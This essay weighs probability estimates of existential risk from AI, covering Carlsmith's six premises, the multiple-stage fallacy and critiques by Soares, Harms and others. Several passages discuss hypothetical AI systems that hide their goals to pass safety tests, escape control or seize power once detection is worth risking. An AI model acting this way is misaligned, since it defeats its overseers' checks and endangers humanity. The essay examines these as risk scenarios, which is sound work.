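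The reviewer reconstructs the argument roughly as a derivation: if a superintelligence would have long-term goals that destroy humanity as a side effect, it could achieve them, and nobody could stop it, then building one would kill everyone. But this conclusion depends on more than goal-directed planning. It also requires claims about how training works and whether safety plans will succeed, which Yudkowsky and Soares support with analogies and examples of AI systems behaving badly. They are nearly certain of the conclusion because they are very confident in several uncertain premises.

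Adams's bound shows how much confidence that takes. The fifth premise is about what to do, so only the other four bear on whether people would die. To guarantee a probability of at least 95%, the doubts about those four must add up to no more than 5%, an average of 1.25% each. If the doubts overlap, somewhat less confidence in each premise could be enough, but the four together can never be more probable than the least probable of them. A reader who gives the second premise 50% therefore gets no more than 50% from this argument. Her credence in extinction could be higher only if she thought it might also happen in some other way.

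*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review in Reason, argues that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. This objection matters most for the fourth premise. If "superintelligent" means, among other things, good at pursuing long-term goals, then a superintelligence will have such goals by definition. But we can't tell from the definition whether companies will build such a system or one that is brilliant at answering questions and has no goals beyond that. The Argument's reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this question. She guesses that current projects will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but not in general.

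### What each conclusion asks of policy

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, with every data centre accounted for. Carlsmith calls the risk "disturbingly substantive" but leaves open what to do about it. This contrast does not necessarily mean that near-certainty justifies drastic action while a 5% risk justifies only caution.

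Yudkowsky's own analogy suggests otherwise. As The Argument reports it, if there is a 50-50 chance that a plane will crash, you ground it first and run the tests afterwards. Most people would also ground a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Tarsney similarly says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". Grounding a plane is an easy decision, though, because the passengers can take another flight. A ban on superintelligence might delay cures for diseases by decades, and if the risk were 5%, the catastrophe would probably not have happened even without the ban.

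Suppose a ban would halve the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 95%, the ban lowers it by 47.5 percentage points, and if it is 5%, by 2.5 points. In the second case, the ban has positive expected value only if it does less than 2.5% as much harm as a catastrophe would. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations may think it easily meets this condition. But when the possible loss is that large, even a tiny probability can seem to justify almost any sacrifice, so it matters a great deal whether the probability estimate is well supported.

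The probability makes a clearer difference to the value of testing. Suppose safe systems pass a safety test 90% of the time, and dangerous ones pass 30% of the time by hiding their goals. A pass lowers a 5% credence that a system is dangerous to 1.7%, but it lowers a 95% credence only to 86%. The result could affect the decision of someone who started at 5%, although 1.7% is still far too high if the danger is extinction. Someone who started at 95% should refuse to deploy the system whether it passes or fails, so the test is of little use to him.

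This helps explain a dispute among people who are all worried about AI. The Argument describes moderates who want to study AI systems as they become more powerful, and who promise to support regulation if the worst predictions turn out to be right. Yudkowsky thinks it is absurd to warn that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to agree to voluntary audits. It would be absurd if the probability of that outcome were 95%, but at 5% an audit could provide valuable information. The case for making the audit voluntary is much weaker.

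The moderate case also depends on the warning coming in time. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any that cause trillions of dollars of damage, but he is not confident that people will respond adequately. Yudkowsky and Soares think waiting is too dangerous, partly because a company might unexpectedly create superintelligence overnight. The reviewer considers this the weakest part of their book. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% but expects no warning could reasonably support a ban sooner than someone who puts it at 50% but expects several clear warnings and a competent response.

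The two camps also disagree about what will persuade people, though being right about that wouldn't make either side right about the risk. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, incrementalists think a moderate message keeps them on good terms with academia, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is ready for a clear and uncompromising one.

Thorstad thinks governments already pay more attention to existential risk from AI than the arguments can support. He cites the international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. He argues that such unprecedented concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and that without one the money would be better spent on problems such as poverty, global health and climate change. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants a worldwide ban,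 but a summit may not need nearly as strong an argument, since it costs little and commits governments to little.

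## Does multiplying credences understate the risk?

Carlsmith's six credences multiply to about 5%. Some critics think his method pushed that number down and would do the same for almost anyone who used it. Yudkowsky named the mistake they have in mind the multiple-stage fallacy, which means making an outcome look improbable by breaking it into many stages and giving each one too low a conditional probability. He thinks people can do this to nearly any proposition, including ones that turn out to be true, and he advises against estimating probabilities this way at all.

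### Six stages to the Republican nomination

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, beginning with a free-for-all among many candidates and ending with a possible fight at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies out to 0.5^6, or 1.6%.

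By March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's figures implied that he then had a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of surviving the last two. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put his chance at 75%. Yudkowsky points out that 75% implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without a market to check against, both figures might have sounded overconfident.

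Trump's victory alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Yudkowsky objects mainly to how Silver handled the last two stages. Silver should have asked how Trump would do in them if he had survived the other four, since a candidate who manages that is probably much stronger than Silver supposed. Using the market's 75% for the last two stages together and keeping Silver's 50% for each of the others gives 0.5^4 × 0.75 = 4.7%, about three times Silver's answer.

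Even that correction may be too large. Traders had seen how Trump won and by how much, whereas in August Silver could only have supposed that Trump would somehow survive four stages, which would justify a smaller update. This is also only one case, and the forecast had already failed in it.

Yudkowsky's other example was a page by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that must go right and multiplied their probabilities. Yudkowsky called the page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) noted that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and had said so in a footnote. He also denied being a sceptic looking for extra stages, saying that he wanted cryonics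 to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Carlsmith knew about the dispute and lists three similar dangers in his report. People may find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier premises were true. Adding premises may lower the final probability, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. The conclusion might also be true even if some of the premises are false.

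### One fact behind several premises

Suppose that AI alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5 are much more probable if it is hard. Premise 3 says that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, premise 4 that power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage, and premise 5 that it disempowers almost all of humanity. The first three columns of numbers below are invented, but the averages match Carlsmith's credences.

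| Premise | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Average | Credence given the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 84% |
| 5 | 70% | 10% | 40% | 66% |

Multiplying the averages by the credences for the other three premises gives the familiar 5.1%. But alignment is either hard or easy in this example, so we should multiply within each case before averaging. If it is hard, the three averaged premises are all true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.441. If it is easy, the probability is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.004. The average of the two is about 0.22, and multiplying it by 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 for the other premises gives 11%.

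The last column shows where the averages went wrong. Premise 3 is seven times as likely if alignment is hard, so assuming premise 3 is true should raise the credence that alignment is hard from 50% to 87.5%. The credence in premise 4 should then be 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.4, or 84%. If premise 4 is true as well, the credence that alignment is hard rises to 94%, and premise 5 should get 66%. The chain rule requires credences that are conditional on the earlier premises, and 65% and 40% are not.

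This illustration doesn't show that Carlsmith made the mistake. He states each credence after the first as conditional on the earlier premises, and his comments suggest that he took the condition seriously. He writes that the probability of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" once he assumes strong incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems. It is unclear whether he adjusted enough. Yudkowsky thinks that people who imagine a surprising event change their minds less than people who see it happen. Kaufman agrees that this is a weakness of staged estimates and a reason to trust them less, though he had tried to allow for it in his own. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would very likely have cheap and powerful computers.

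Nate Soares makes a more general version of the charge in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. He argues that the future often goes in a direction nobody described, so if the first few stages on someone's list do happen, that person was probably "onto something", and the later stages deserve more confidence too.

Carlsmith agrees, but he doubts that the premises physically affect each other much. Whether alignment is easy has little effect on when advanced AI arrives or how competently society responds. He thinks the most likely connection is the reliability of the people making the predictions, since each premise that comes true would be evidence that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

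That kind of connection can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a pessimist understands AI correctly. If he is right, each of four stages has a 90% chance of happening, and if her own view is right, each has a 30% chance. Her average credence for any one stage is 42%, and multiplying four of those gives 3%. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.9^4 + 0.8 × 0.3^4, or about 14%. If the first three stages happen, she should be 87% confident that the pessimist is right and give the fourth stage an 82% chance. To arrive at that 82% in advance, she has to imagine trusting someone she now thinks is probably wrong.

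### Can AI do a trillion dollars of damage and no more?

Soares thinks premise 5 is more probable given premise 4 than Carlsmith allows, because he expects few AI systems to be able to cause $1 trillion of damage but unable to kill everyone. A slightly better understanding of biology or engineering might turn a useless plan into a decisive one, so AI systems could pass quickly from the first level of capability to the second. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a closer connection between disasters of the two sizes.

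If Carlsmith raised his credence in premise 5 from 40% to 60% and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. Raising it to 80% would give about 10%. He later raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but he didn't say whether a higher credence in premise 5 was the reason.

However, the argument doesn't settle how the probability of premise 4 should change. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's figures imply a 26% chance that humanity loses power, a 39% chance of a disaster that causes over $1 trillion of damage without humanity losing power, and a 35% chance of neither. If these intermediate disasters are rarer than he thought, most of the 39% has to move to the other two outcomes. Moving all of it to the loss of power would raise his overall estimate from 5% to 13%. But if a system that is too weak to take over is usually also too weak to do $1 trillion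 of damage, much of the 39% belongs with the cases where neither happens. The probability of premise 5 would then rise and that of premise 4 would fall, and the overall estimate could stay at 5%.

Soares would presumably move most of it towards catastrophe, because he expects capabilities to increase quickly and society to respond badly. Carlsmith could consistently reject these substantive claims about AI while accepting that the two premises are closely connected.

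### Reluctance to give high probabilities

People often avoid probabilities close to 100%. If 95% is the right credence for each of six stages, the right overall probability is 74%. Someone who gives each stage 85% instead, perhaps because it feels more modest, gets 38%. With ten stages, the two results are 60% and 20%. An overall probability of 90% requires an average of about 98% for each of six stages, or 99% for each of ten.

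Yudkowsky thinks this is especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence. They know that events people call 90% certain tend to happen less than 90% of the time, so they hesitate to give probabilities that high even when they are right. If they apply this caution separately to every stage, the effect compounds, and they can end up extremely confident that the outcome won't happen.

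Soares's rule of thumb is that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every stage, their credences will drift towards 50%, and the product for an argument with n stages will be near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three in his shorter version. Soares observes that 5% lies comfortably between these, and he worries that the credences are "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

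Carlsmith's numbers don't fit this explanation very well. If the number of stages determined his answer, his three-premise version should have given about eight times the risk of his six-premise version, but both gave about 5%. Although he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, this suggests that he wasn't just writing down middling numbers. He was also willing to give a high credence where he thought it was justified, since he gave the last premise 95%.

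The effect is clearer in Soares's own numbers. For Carlsmith's three-premise version, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version, he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He was certain that there would be strong incentives to build the systems, so adding that premise should not have changed his credence that safe ones are hard to build. Yet that credence was 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. Soares had expected something like this before he did the calculation, and he took it as a sign that he too had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

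A consistent person could split an argument into as many stages as she liked without changing the answer. Suppose she thinks that, if Carlsmith's first three premises are true, there is a 26% chance that humanity loses power. If she adds a stage in which AI systems cause over $1 trillion of damage, and thinks that is 65% likely, her credence that humanity loses power given such damage has to be 40%, because 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. If she then adds a stage in which the damage exceeds $10 trillion, and thinks that is 80% likely once it has exceeded $1 trillion, her last credence has to rise to 50%. If she leaves it at 40%, the total falls to 21%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. Almost everyone losing power already implies enormous damage, so listing the damage separately can't make the loss of power less likely.

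Kaufman admits that he made a related mistake. The first version of his cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of failure for some unlisted reason, which alone would have divided his answer by four. He noticed and corrected the problem in a later version, but Yudkowsky still considered the page misleading.

Using fewer stages doesn't fully solve the problem either. Carlsmith warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. His example, in his reply to Soares, is the prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone estimating that probability should break it into parts. He thinks it takes "discriminating taste" to divide an argument into the number of parts it really has. If one fact would make several premises true together, he would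 make that fact a premise. In Trump's case, one could ask how likely he is to be a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he is to win the nomination if he is one and if he isn't.

Carlsmith thinks three premises are close to the fewest that the argument for AI risk can use: advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time. Reasonable people can be uncertain about each for different reasons. This seems right, and it answers the charge that he lengthened the argument to make the risk look small, but it doesn't show that he gave the right credence to each part of it.

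### Routes the premises leave out

Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound and would add only a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

Soares thinks the bound is much further from the truth than that. When Carlsmith asked which cases he had in mind, he mostly mentioned systems that escape or start acting in the world without anyone deciding to deploy them, and a general category of strange events that violate some part of a premise. Carlsmith's own list includes cases where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. Carlsmith doubts that all of these together account for close to half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would less than double his estimate.

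Carlsmith's figures imply a 31% chance that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, but safe ones are not much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. If 5% of these cases still ended in catastrophe, that would add 1.6 percentage points to his total, which fits his adjustment of a point or two. If 20% did, it would add 6 points and more than double the total. A reader who expects governments and companies to be careless even when safe systems are not much harder to build would therefore need a much bigger adjustment than his.

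Soares's broader objection is that Carlsmith's report structures the argument so that catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, while survival requires only one to go right. He points out that Carlsmith's positive versions of the argument keep this structure. If someone gives 50% to each of six ways to survive, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed, the chance that at least one works is 63/64. So he finds it "no consolation" that a 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of survival.

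Soares suggests describing survival as a list of requirements instead. For example, humanity might survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his own numbers. He wants to show that a person can feel equally reasonable while reaching the opposite conclusion.

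Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that its result depends almost entirely on whether survival requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive with only ten years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve alignment if it is easy. His own first premise gives a clearer exception, because if nobody can build APS systems by 2070, people can survive until then however hard alignment is.

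The 22.5% is therefore a lower bound on survival, just as 5% is a lower bound on catastrophe. The two are consistent, because the risk could lie anywhere from 5% to 77.5%. Narrowing the range requires estimating how often people would survive with at least one requirement unmet. For overall survival to be 95%, they would have to survive in about 94% of those cases. A reader who finds that far too high, even after allowing for worlds where nobody can build the systems, has a good reason to think Carlsmith's estimate is too low.

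The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related objection when he reviewed the report. In strategy board games, players often think about win conditions, positions so strong that they can expect to win from there. Lifland thinks forecasters should ask how humanity could reach such a position with AI. For instance, the leading developers might agree to slow down, use safer kinds of AI to watch for dangerous systems, and do extensive alignment research in the meantime. Carlsmith's premises instead concern whether a particular kind of disaster will happen, and Lifland suspects this leads readers to underestimate the risk.

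His main reason is that it takes only one developer to cause the disaster. A reader may think it unlikely that a particular system will disempower humanity, but find it much harder to picture a world in which no developer will ever deploy a system that could. Suppose there is a 1% risk of catastrophe every year until the world reaches that state. The total risk is about 10% if that takes ten years and about 39% if it takes fifty. None of the six premises covers how long it will take.

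Carlsmith replied that aiming for a nearly ideal future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people will misuse AI systems that follow instructions. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys disastrous systems, and said his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that one could leave out the other dangers and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

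Lifland accepts that Carlsmith's framing should technically be fine, so he is objecting to how people estimate the probabilities. Premise 4 concerns "some" systems, and Carlsmith discusses the number of developers at length when he defends it, so a careful reader could include everything Lifland is worried about. But asking both questions and comparing the answers would be a better test than rewording the same six premises.

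### How much of the disagreement comes from the method?

Soares used Carlsmith's six premises and got 69%, so the six-premise format doesn't necessarily produce a low answer. His total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and premises 3 and 5 account for more than half of that difference on a log scale. Soares gives them 90% and 95%, while Carlsmith gives both 40%. If only those two credences differed, Soares's total would still be over five times as high.

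On premise 3, Soares thinks alignment is too hard to solve in the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He doesn't claim that it is harder than every other technical problem people have faced. He imagines a team that sees its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans stop appearing, or one that deploys a dangerous system because a foreign government has already deployed a copy. He compares hoping that alignment won't be very hard to hoping that new code won't have bugs.

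Carlsmith expects much more warning and much more time. He thinks developers will probably spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem, and will deploy those systems in limited settings and withdraw them when something goes wrong. He also thinks a company's leaders would react far more strongly if they found an AI planning to kill everyone.

The disagreement about premise 5 is similar. Soares points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about biological risks. He predicts that it won't lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although the benefits of that research are doubtful and only a few academics defend it. AI companies would have far more money and influence than those academics. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thinks the reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents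 at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island is evidence for the opposite view. If an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and possibly threats of war against countries that built large computing centres. Soares agrees that such an event might change minds but thinks events are unlikely to take such a specific course.

Carlsmith explains the gap by saying that he is somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many separate things, including how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve and how competent people will be. Where Soares gives over 90%, Carlsmith often leaves considerable room for doubt, "and this adds up". That could be either a well-founded disagreement or the fallacy itself. To tell which, one has to examine the reasons for each doubt and check whether he keeps relying on the same optimism after assuming that it was mistaken.

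### What the chain rule can and cannot defend

People often reply to Yudkowsky that multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy because the chain rule is a theorem. This is correct, and he doesn't deny it, but the theorem doesn't help anyone choose the credences or find routes that bypass the listed stages. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is unfortunate because it sounds like an objection to having stages at all. Anyone who makes this criticism should be able to say which credence is too low or which route is missing.

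Kaufman goes further and argues that staged estimates usually help. People have little to go on when they guess the probability of something large and uncertain. Listing the steps makes them think about what has to happen and protects them from the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also complains that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of failure, one of which Kaufman disputes. A fair test would compare the successes and failures of many such forecasts.

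As an example of success, he cites the way businesses predict how many people will complete a process such as buying something from a website. They estimate what share of visitors will get through each step and multiply the shares, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. This is good evidence that multiplication is useful, but businesses have conditional data that AI forecasters lack. A shop can count how many of the people who reached the payment page went on to pay. AI forecasters have no record of civilisations in which AI caused $1 trillion of damage, so they have to imagine that condition, and Yudkowsky expects people to go wrong when they do.

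Carlsmith adds that finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. Someone who skips the stages and guesses the overall probability of an AI catastrophe still has to judge the same uncertain matters, and critics will find it harder to see how they did so.

### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He listed five ways to avoid catastrophe and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones failing. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, set out the numbers and criticised them in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

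| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance that it works | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

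Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find this reassuring. He thinks a person is much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and he wants more people to work on alignment. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty is unjustified, because their conclusion depends on many disputed claims all being true.

He had anticipated the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agrees that people can make almost anything look improbable with enough stages and false modesty, but says they can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring how many things an outcome requires. He says he conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He also thinks his case differs from Silver's, because a candidate who had survived the early stages would very likely survive the later ones, whereas it is still far from guaranteed that everyone dies if AI systems are misaligned and there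 are no warnings.

Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but he thinks someone can state the condition without applying it. In his best example, Bentham's Bulldog expects in the second row that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI towards responses that people prefer, will make AI systems safe enough without special effort. In the third row, Bentham's Bulldog assumes that this has failed, yet his reasons for optimism include directing the systems' drives through reinforcement learning and training them in many environments. Harms replies that anyone who reaches the third row already knows that this kind of training didn't work.

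Both alignment rows are 70%, so together they give a 91% chance of solving alignment. If the failure of ordinary training is a sign that alignment is hard, the second 70% should be lower. Reducing it to 30% would more than double the final risk, from 2.6% to 6%. That 30% may be too low, because some of Bentham's Bulldog's other reasons for optimism, such as building a lie detector for AI systems or using AI to help with the research, would still partly hold if RLHF failed. But he needs to explain why the second attempt would be as likely to succeed as the first.

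A commenter called 1a3orn objected that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" loosely, to mean ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that he should have considered this reading, and that much of his criticism of RLHF in particular might then miss the point. But this reading strengthens the charge of double counting. If the second row already includes the best ordinary methods, then those have also failed by the third row, and there are fewer left to try.

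Harms also thinks 60% is far too high for the fourth row. For near misses to save humanity, AI systems must do something frightening, and people must notice, organise to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own point that five stages with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening. Replacing 60% with 33% raises the original 2.6% to 4.3%. Using the lower figure for alignment methods as well raises it to about 10%.

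This reply is open to the same objection that Harms makes elsewhere. He splits one event into five stages and suggests that the product of their probabilities must be low. If an AI has done something so frightening that governments united to fight it and won, a ban may be much more than 80% likely. Five stages at 95% would give 77%, which is higher than the figure he calls overconfident. His list shows that a successful shutdown has several requirements, but not whether they are likely to fail separately.

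Harms has a stronger objection to Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion of taking the "outside view" on each step, which roughly means relying on general experience instead of the details of the case. He imagines doing this for every year of the next century. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year, because 99% feels reasonable for a year she knows nothing about, she will conclude that there is a 63% chance of disaster by the end of the century. This overstates the risk instead of understating it, but the error has the same source. She relied on a general feeling of uncertainty when she should have asked what a world that had already survived for decades would be like.

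Some of the disagreement is about what the 2.6% is meant to measure. Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so his total is much higher. Harms adds that AI systems could gradually outcompete people without a clear takeover, or that a single rogue system could threaten everyone even if most systems were aligned. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of.

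The 2.6% counts the chance that people stop in time as a reason for optimism. Harms objects that that chance is partly a reason to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, who want people to stop because they think the technology is so dangerous. He would rather ask only whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether things will go well if they do. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 5% if it is built is overconfident or uninformed. Dividing 2.6% by the 90% chance that somebody builds it gives 2.9%, below his limit. But without the chance that a near miss leads to a shutdown, Bentham's Bulldog's remaining figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%.

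## Does multiplying credences overstate the risk?

People who avoid extreme probabilities avoid very low ones too. If a forecaster gives 15% to a premise that should get 5%, the final probability is three times too high. Some critics think such mistakes make Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk too high, while Soares argues in his comments on Carlsmith's report that it is too low.

### Middling credences for unlikely premises

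Suppose the right credence in each of three premises is 5%, given that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. A forecaster who gives each premise 15% instead gets 0.15^3, or about 1 in 300. Each estimate is three times too high, so the result is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times too high.

The same ten-point error matters much less when the correct credence is high. If three premises should each get 95% but get 85%, the product falls from 86% to 61%, which is still more than two thirds of the correct value. A forecaster would have to lower ten credences from 95% to 85% to cancel the effect of raising one from 5% to 15%.

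In percentage points, though, the second mistake is far larger, at 24 points compared with a third of a point for the first. Which measure matters depends on the decision. An error of a third of a point won't change anyone's mind about whether a catastrophe is likely. But the same error would lead a charity comparing work on AI with work on malaria to overvalue the AI work by a factor of 27.

Soares's rule of thumb was that credences drift towards 50%, so six premises tend to give about 1.6% whatever the subject. This drift pulls the answer towards 1.6% whether the truth is well above or well below that. If the right credence for each of six premises is 20%, the right product is 0.0064%, and a forecaster who gives each one 50% overstates the risk by a factor of more than 200.

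A critic who explains Carlsmith's 5% in this way has to say which premises should have much lower credences than he gave them. His lowest credences are 40%, for premise 3 (safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones) and premise 5 (power-seeking disempowers almost all of humanity). If both should be 5%, the product of all his credences falls to 0.08%. Such a mistake would be understandable, since few people like to say 5% about a claim that thoughtful colleagues take seriously, and when a premise uses a phrase as vague as "much harder to develop", a credence of 40% may partly express uncertainty about what the phrase means.

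Forgetting the conditions can also inflate a product, because the truth of one premise sometimes makes the next less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that governments would fail to contain power-seeking AI systems as things stand, but only a 30% chance after a disaster had frightened them. If she uses 60% for premise 5, which assumes such a disaster, she doubles the final probability. Carlsmith gives some reason to expect a strong response. He thinks that in 1950 he would have overestimated how many countries would have nuclear weapons by 2021, and he notes that people have held back from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But he also points out that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of detection. In that case, governments could have too little time after the disaster to prevent the loss of control.

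### Requirements hidden inside a premise

A forecaster can also overlook how much a single premise requires, as Carlsmith warns. He says expanding his own argument into many more premises "might well be valuable", but he doesn't attempt it.

Premise 3 combines the difficulty of making systems safe with the temptation to deploy unsafe ones. Suppose a reader gives the whole premise 40% and then splits it. She thinks there is a 50% chance that making systems safe will be hard. If it is, developers might deploy an unsafe system because it deceives them. For that, its goals must extend beyond the test, it must have enough to gain from deployment, it must be able to pass as safe, and nobody must catch it. She gives each of these four conditions 60%, so the chance of all four is 13%. Developers might also deploy an unsafe system without being deceived, because it is so useful or because they overestimate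 their control over it, and she gives that 40%.

If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.87 × 0.60), or 48%. Her credence in premise 3 should then be 0.50 × 0.48 = 24%, and with Carlsmith's other credences the overall risk falls from 5.1% to 3.1%.

Soares would suspect that she lowered the number just by adding stages, and he might be right. A system that plans years ahead probably meets several of the four conditions for deception at once. If she puts the probability of meeting all four at 40% instead of 13%, premise 3 comes to 32% and the total to 4.1%. She can't tell from the split which figure is correct, but she can see what her original 40% implies. If she keeps that figure and still thinks there is only a 50% chance that safety will be hard, she must believe that unsafe systems would tempt somebody in 80% of the cases where safety is hard.

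The AI researcher Katja Grace has done something similar for a simpler argument, which is roughly that superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for people, and that the future will therefore go badly. She lists gaps in each step. Companies might want systems that pursue goals only in a sense too weak to be dangerous. Training might give systems values close enough to ours. Systems more intelligent than any person might still be unable to overpower people who have good tools and work together. She also suspects that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to corporations, which pursue their own goals and can do many things no individual can, yet haven't destroyed the world.

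Grace's readers argued at length about the gap she had pointed out concerning values. People who worry about AI often describe human values as fragile, meaning that a future missing just one of them could be worthless. Grace replied that a face without a nose looks badly wrong too, but programs that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. Soares answered that she should look at the image the program rated most facelike of all possible images and see whether it looks human. Other readers objected that image generators produce typical faces rather than searching for the most facelike image. One reader set a generator to produce its most probable face and got an ordinary one. Another predicted that searching for the image that a face-recognition program scored highest would produce something grotesque.

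Both sides could be right about faces. The risk from AI depends on whether future systems will mostly imitate the kinds of choices people make or will search for whatever scores highest on a standard they have learned. An imperfect standard is much more dangerous in the second case. Someone who gives a single credence to "the system's goals will be bad" can easily miss that the claim depends on which kind of system is built.

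Grace concluded that the gaps might close in dangerous ways often enough to make the risk a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. One reader, who put the risk at 80%, suggested listing the obstacles humanity would still face in each scenario where a gap matters. This test is fair because a gap in one argument for catastrophe doesn't rule out other ways of reaching it. But the list needs the same scrutiny as the original argument, since each obstacle also has to be hard to overcome.

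### Weak support and selected forecasters

In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad discusses leading estimates of existential risk that he thinks are too high. Three of the posts are about Carlsmith's report, and others cover climate change and biological risks. In his paper on the power-seeking theorems, Thorstad also argues against one of the supports for premise 3, the inference that AI systems would pursue power because it is useful to them.

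If Thorstad is right, there is one less argument for premise 3, but that doesn't make the premise false. A reader's credence should return to whatever it would have been without that argument. Suppose she would have given the premise 20% because developers understand so little about how their systems work, but she raised it to 40% because of the argument from instrumental convergence. If Thorstad convinces her that this argument is worthless, she should go back to 20%, which halves the overall risk to 2.6%.

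That may not be enough for Thorstad's purposes. He has said that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be frightening on many moral views, including his own, and that people who want to resist the focus on existential risk should usually aim to show that the risk is a fair bit lower. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the total falls below 1% only if the credence in premise 3 is below 8%. A reader who has lost one reason to believe the premise wouldn't normally go that low. She would need evidence that safe systems will be easy to build, or that hardly anyone will be tempted by unsafe ones.

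Carlsmith's two doubts, that the story is very specific and that the people around him are selected for concern about AI, apply to the argument as a whole. He still thinks people can reasonably make some long-range predictions, such as a larger economy or a hotter climate. His premises are also less specific than a story about one rogue machine, since they allow any number of systems to seek power by any method. But they assume that the most important systems will plan towards objectives, and if AI develops in some other way, several of the premises could fail together.

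Carlsmith reminds readers that he is selected for concern about AI, since he chose to work on it. Selection can bias a group even if everyone in it reasons honestly. Suppose ten people study the argument and put the risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Their average is 4.3%, but if only the four with the highest estimates make a career of the subject, the average within the field will be 9.5%.

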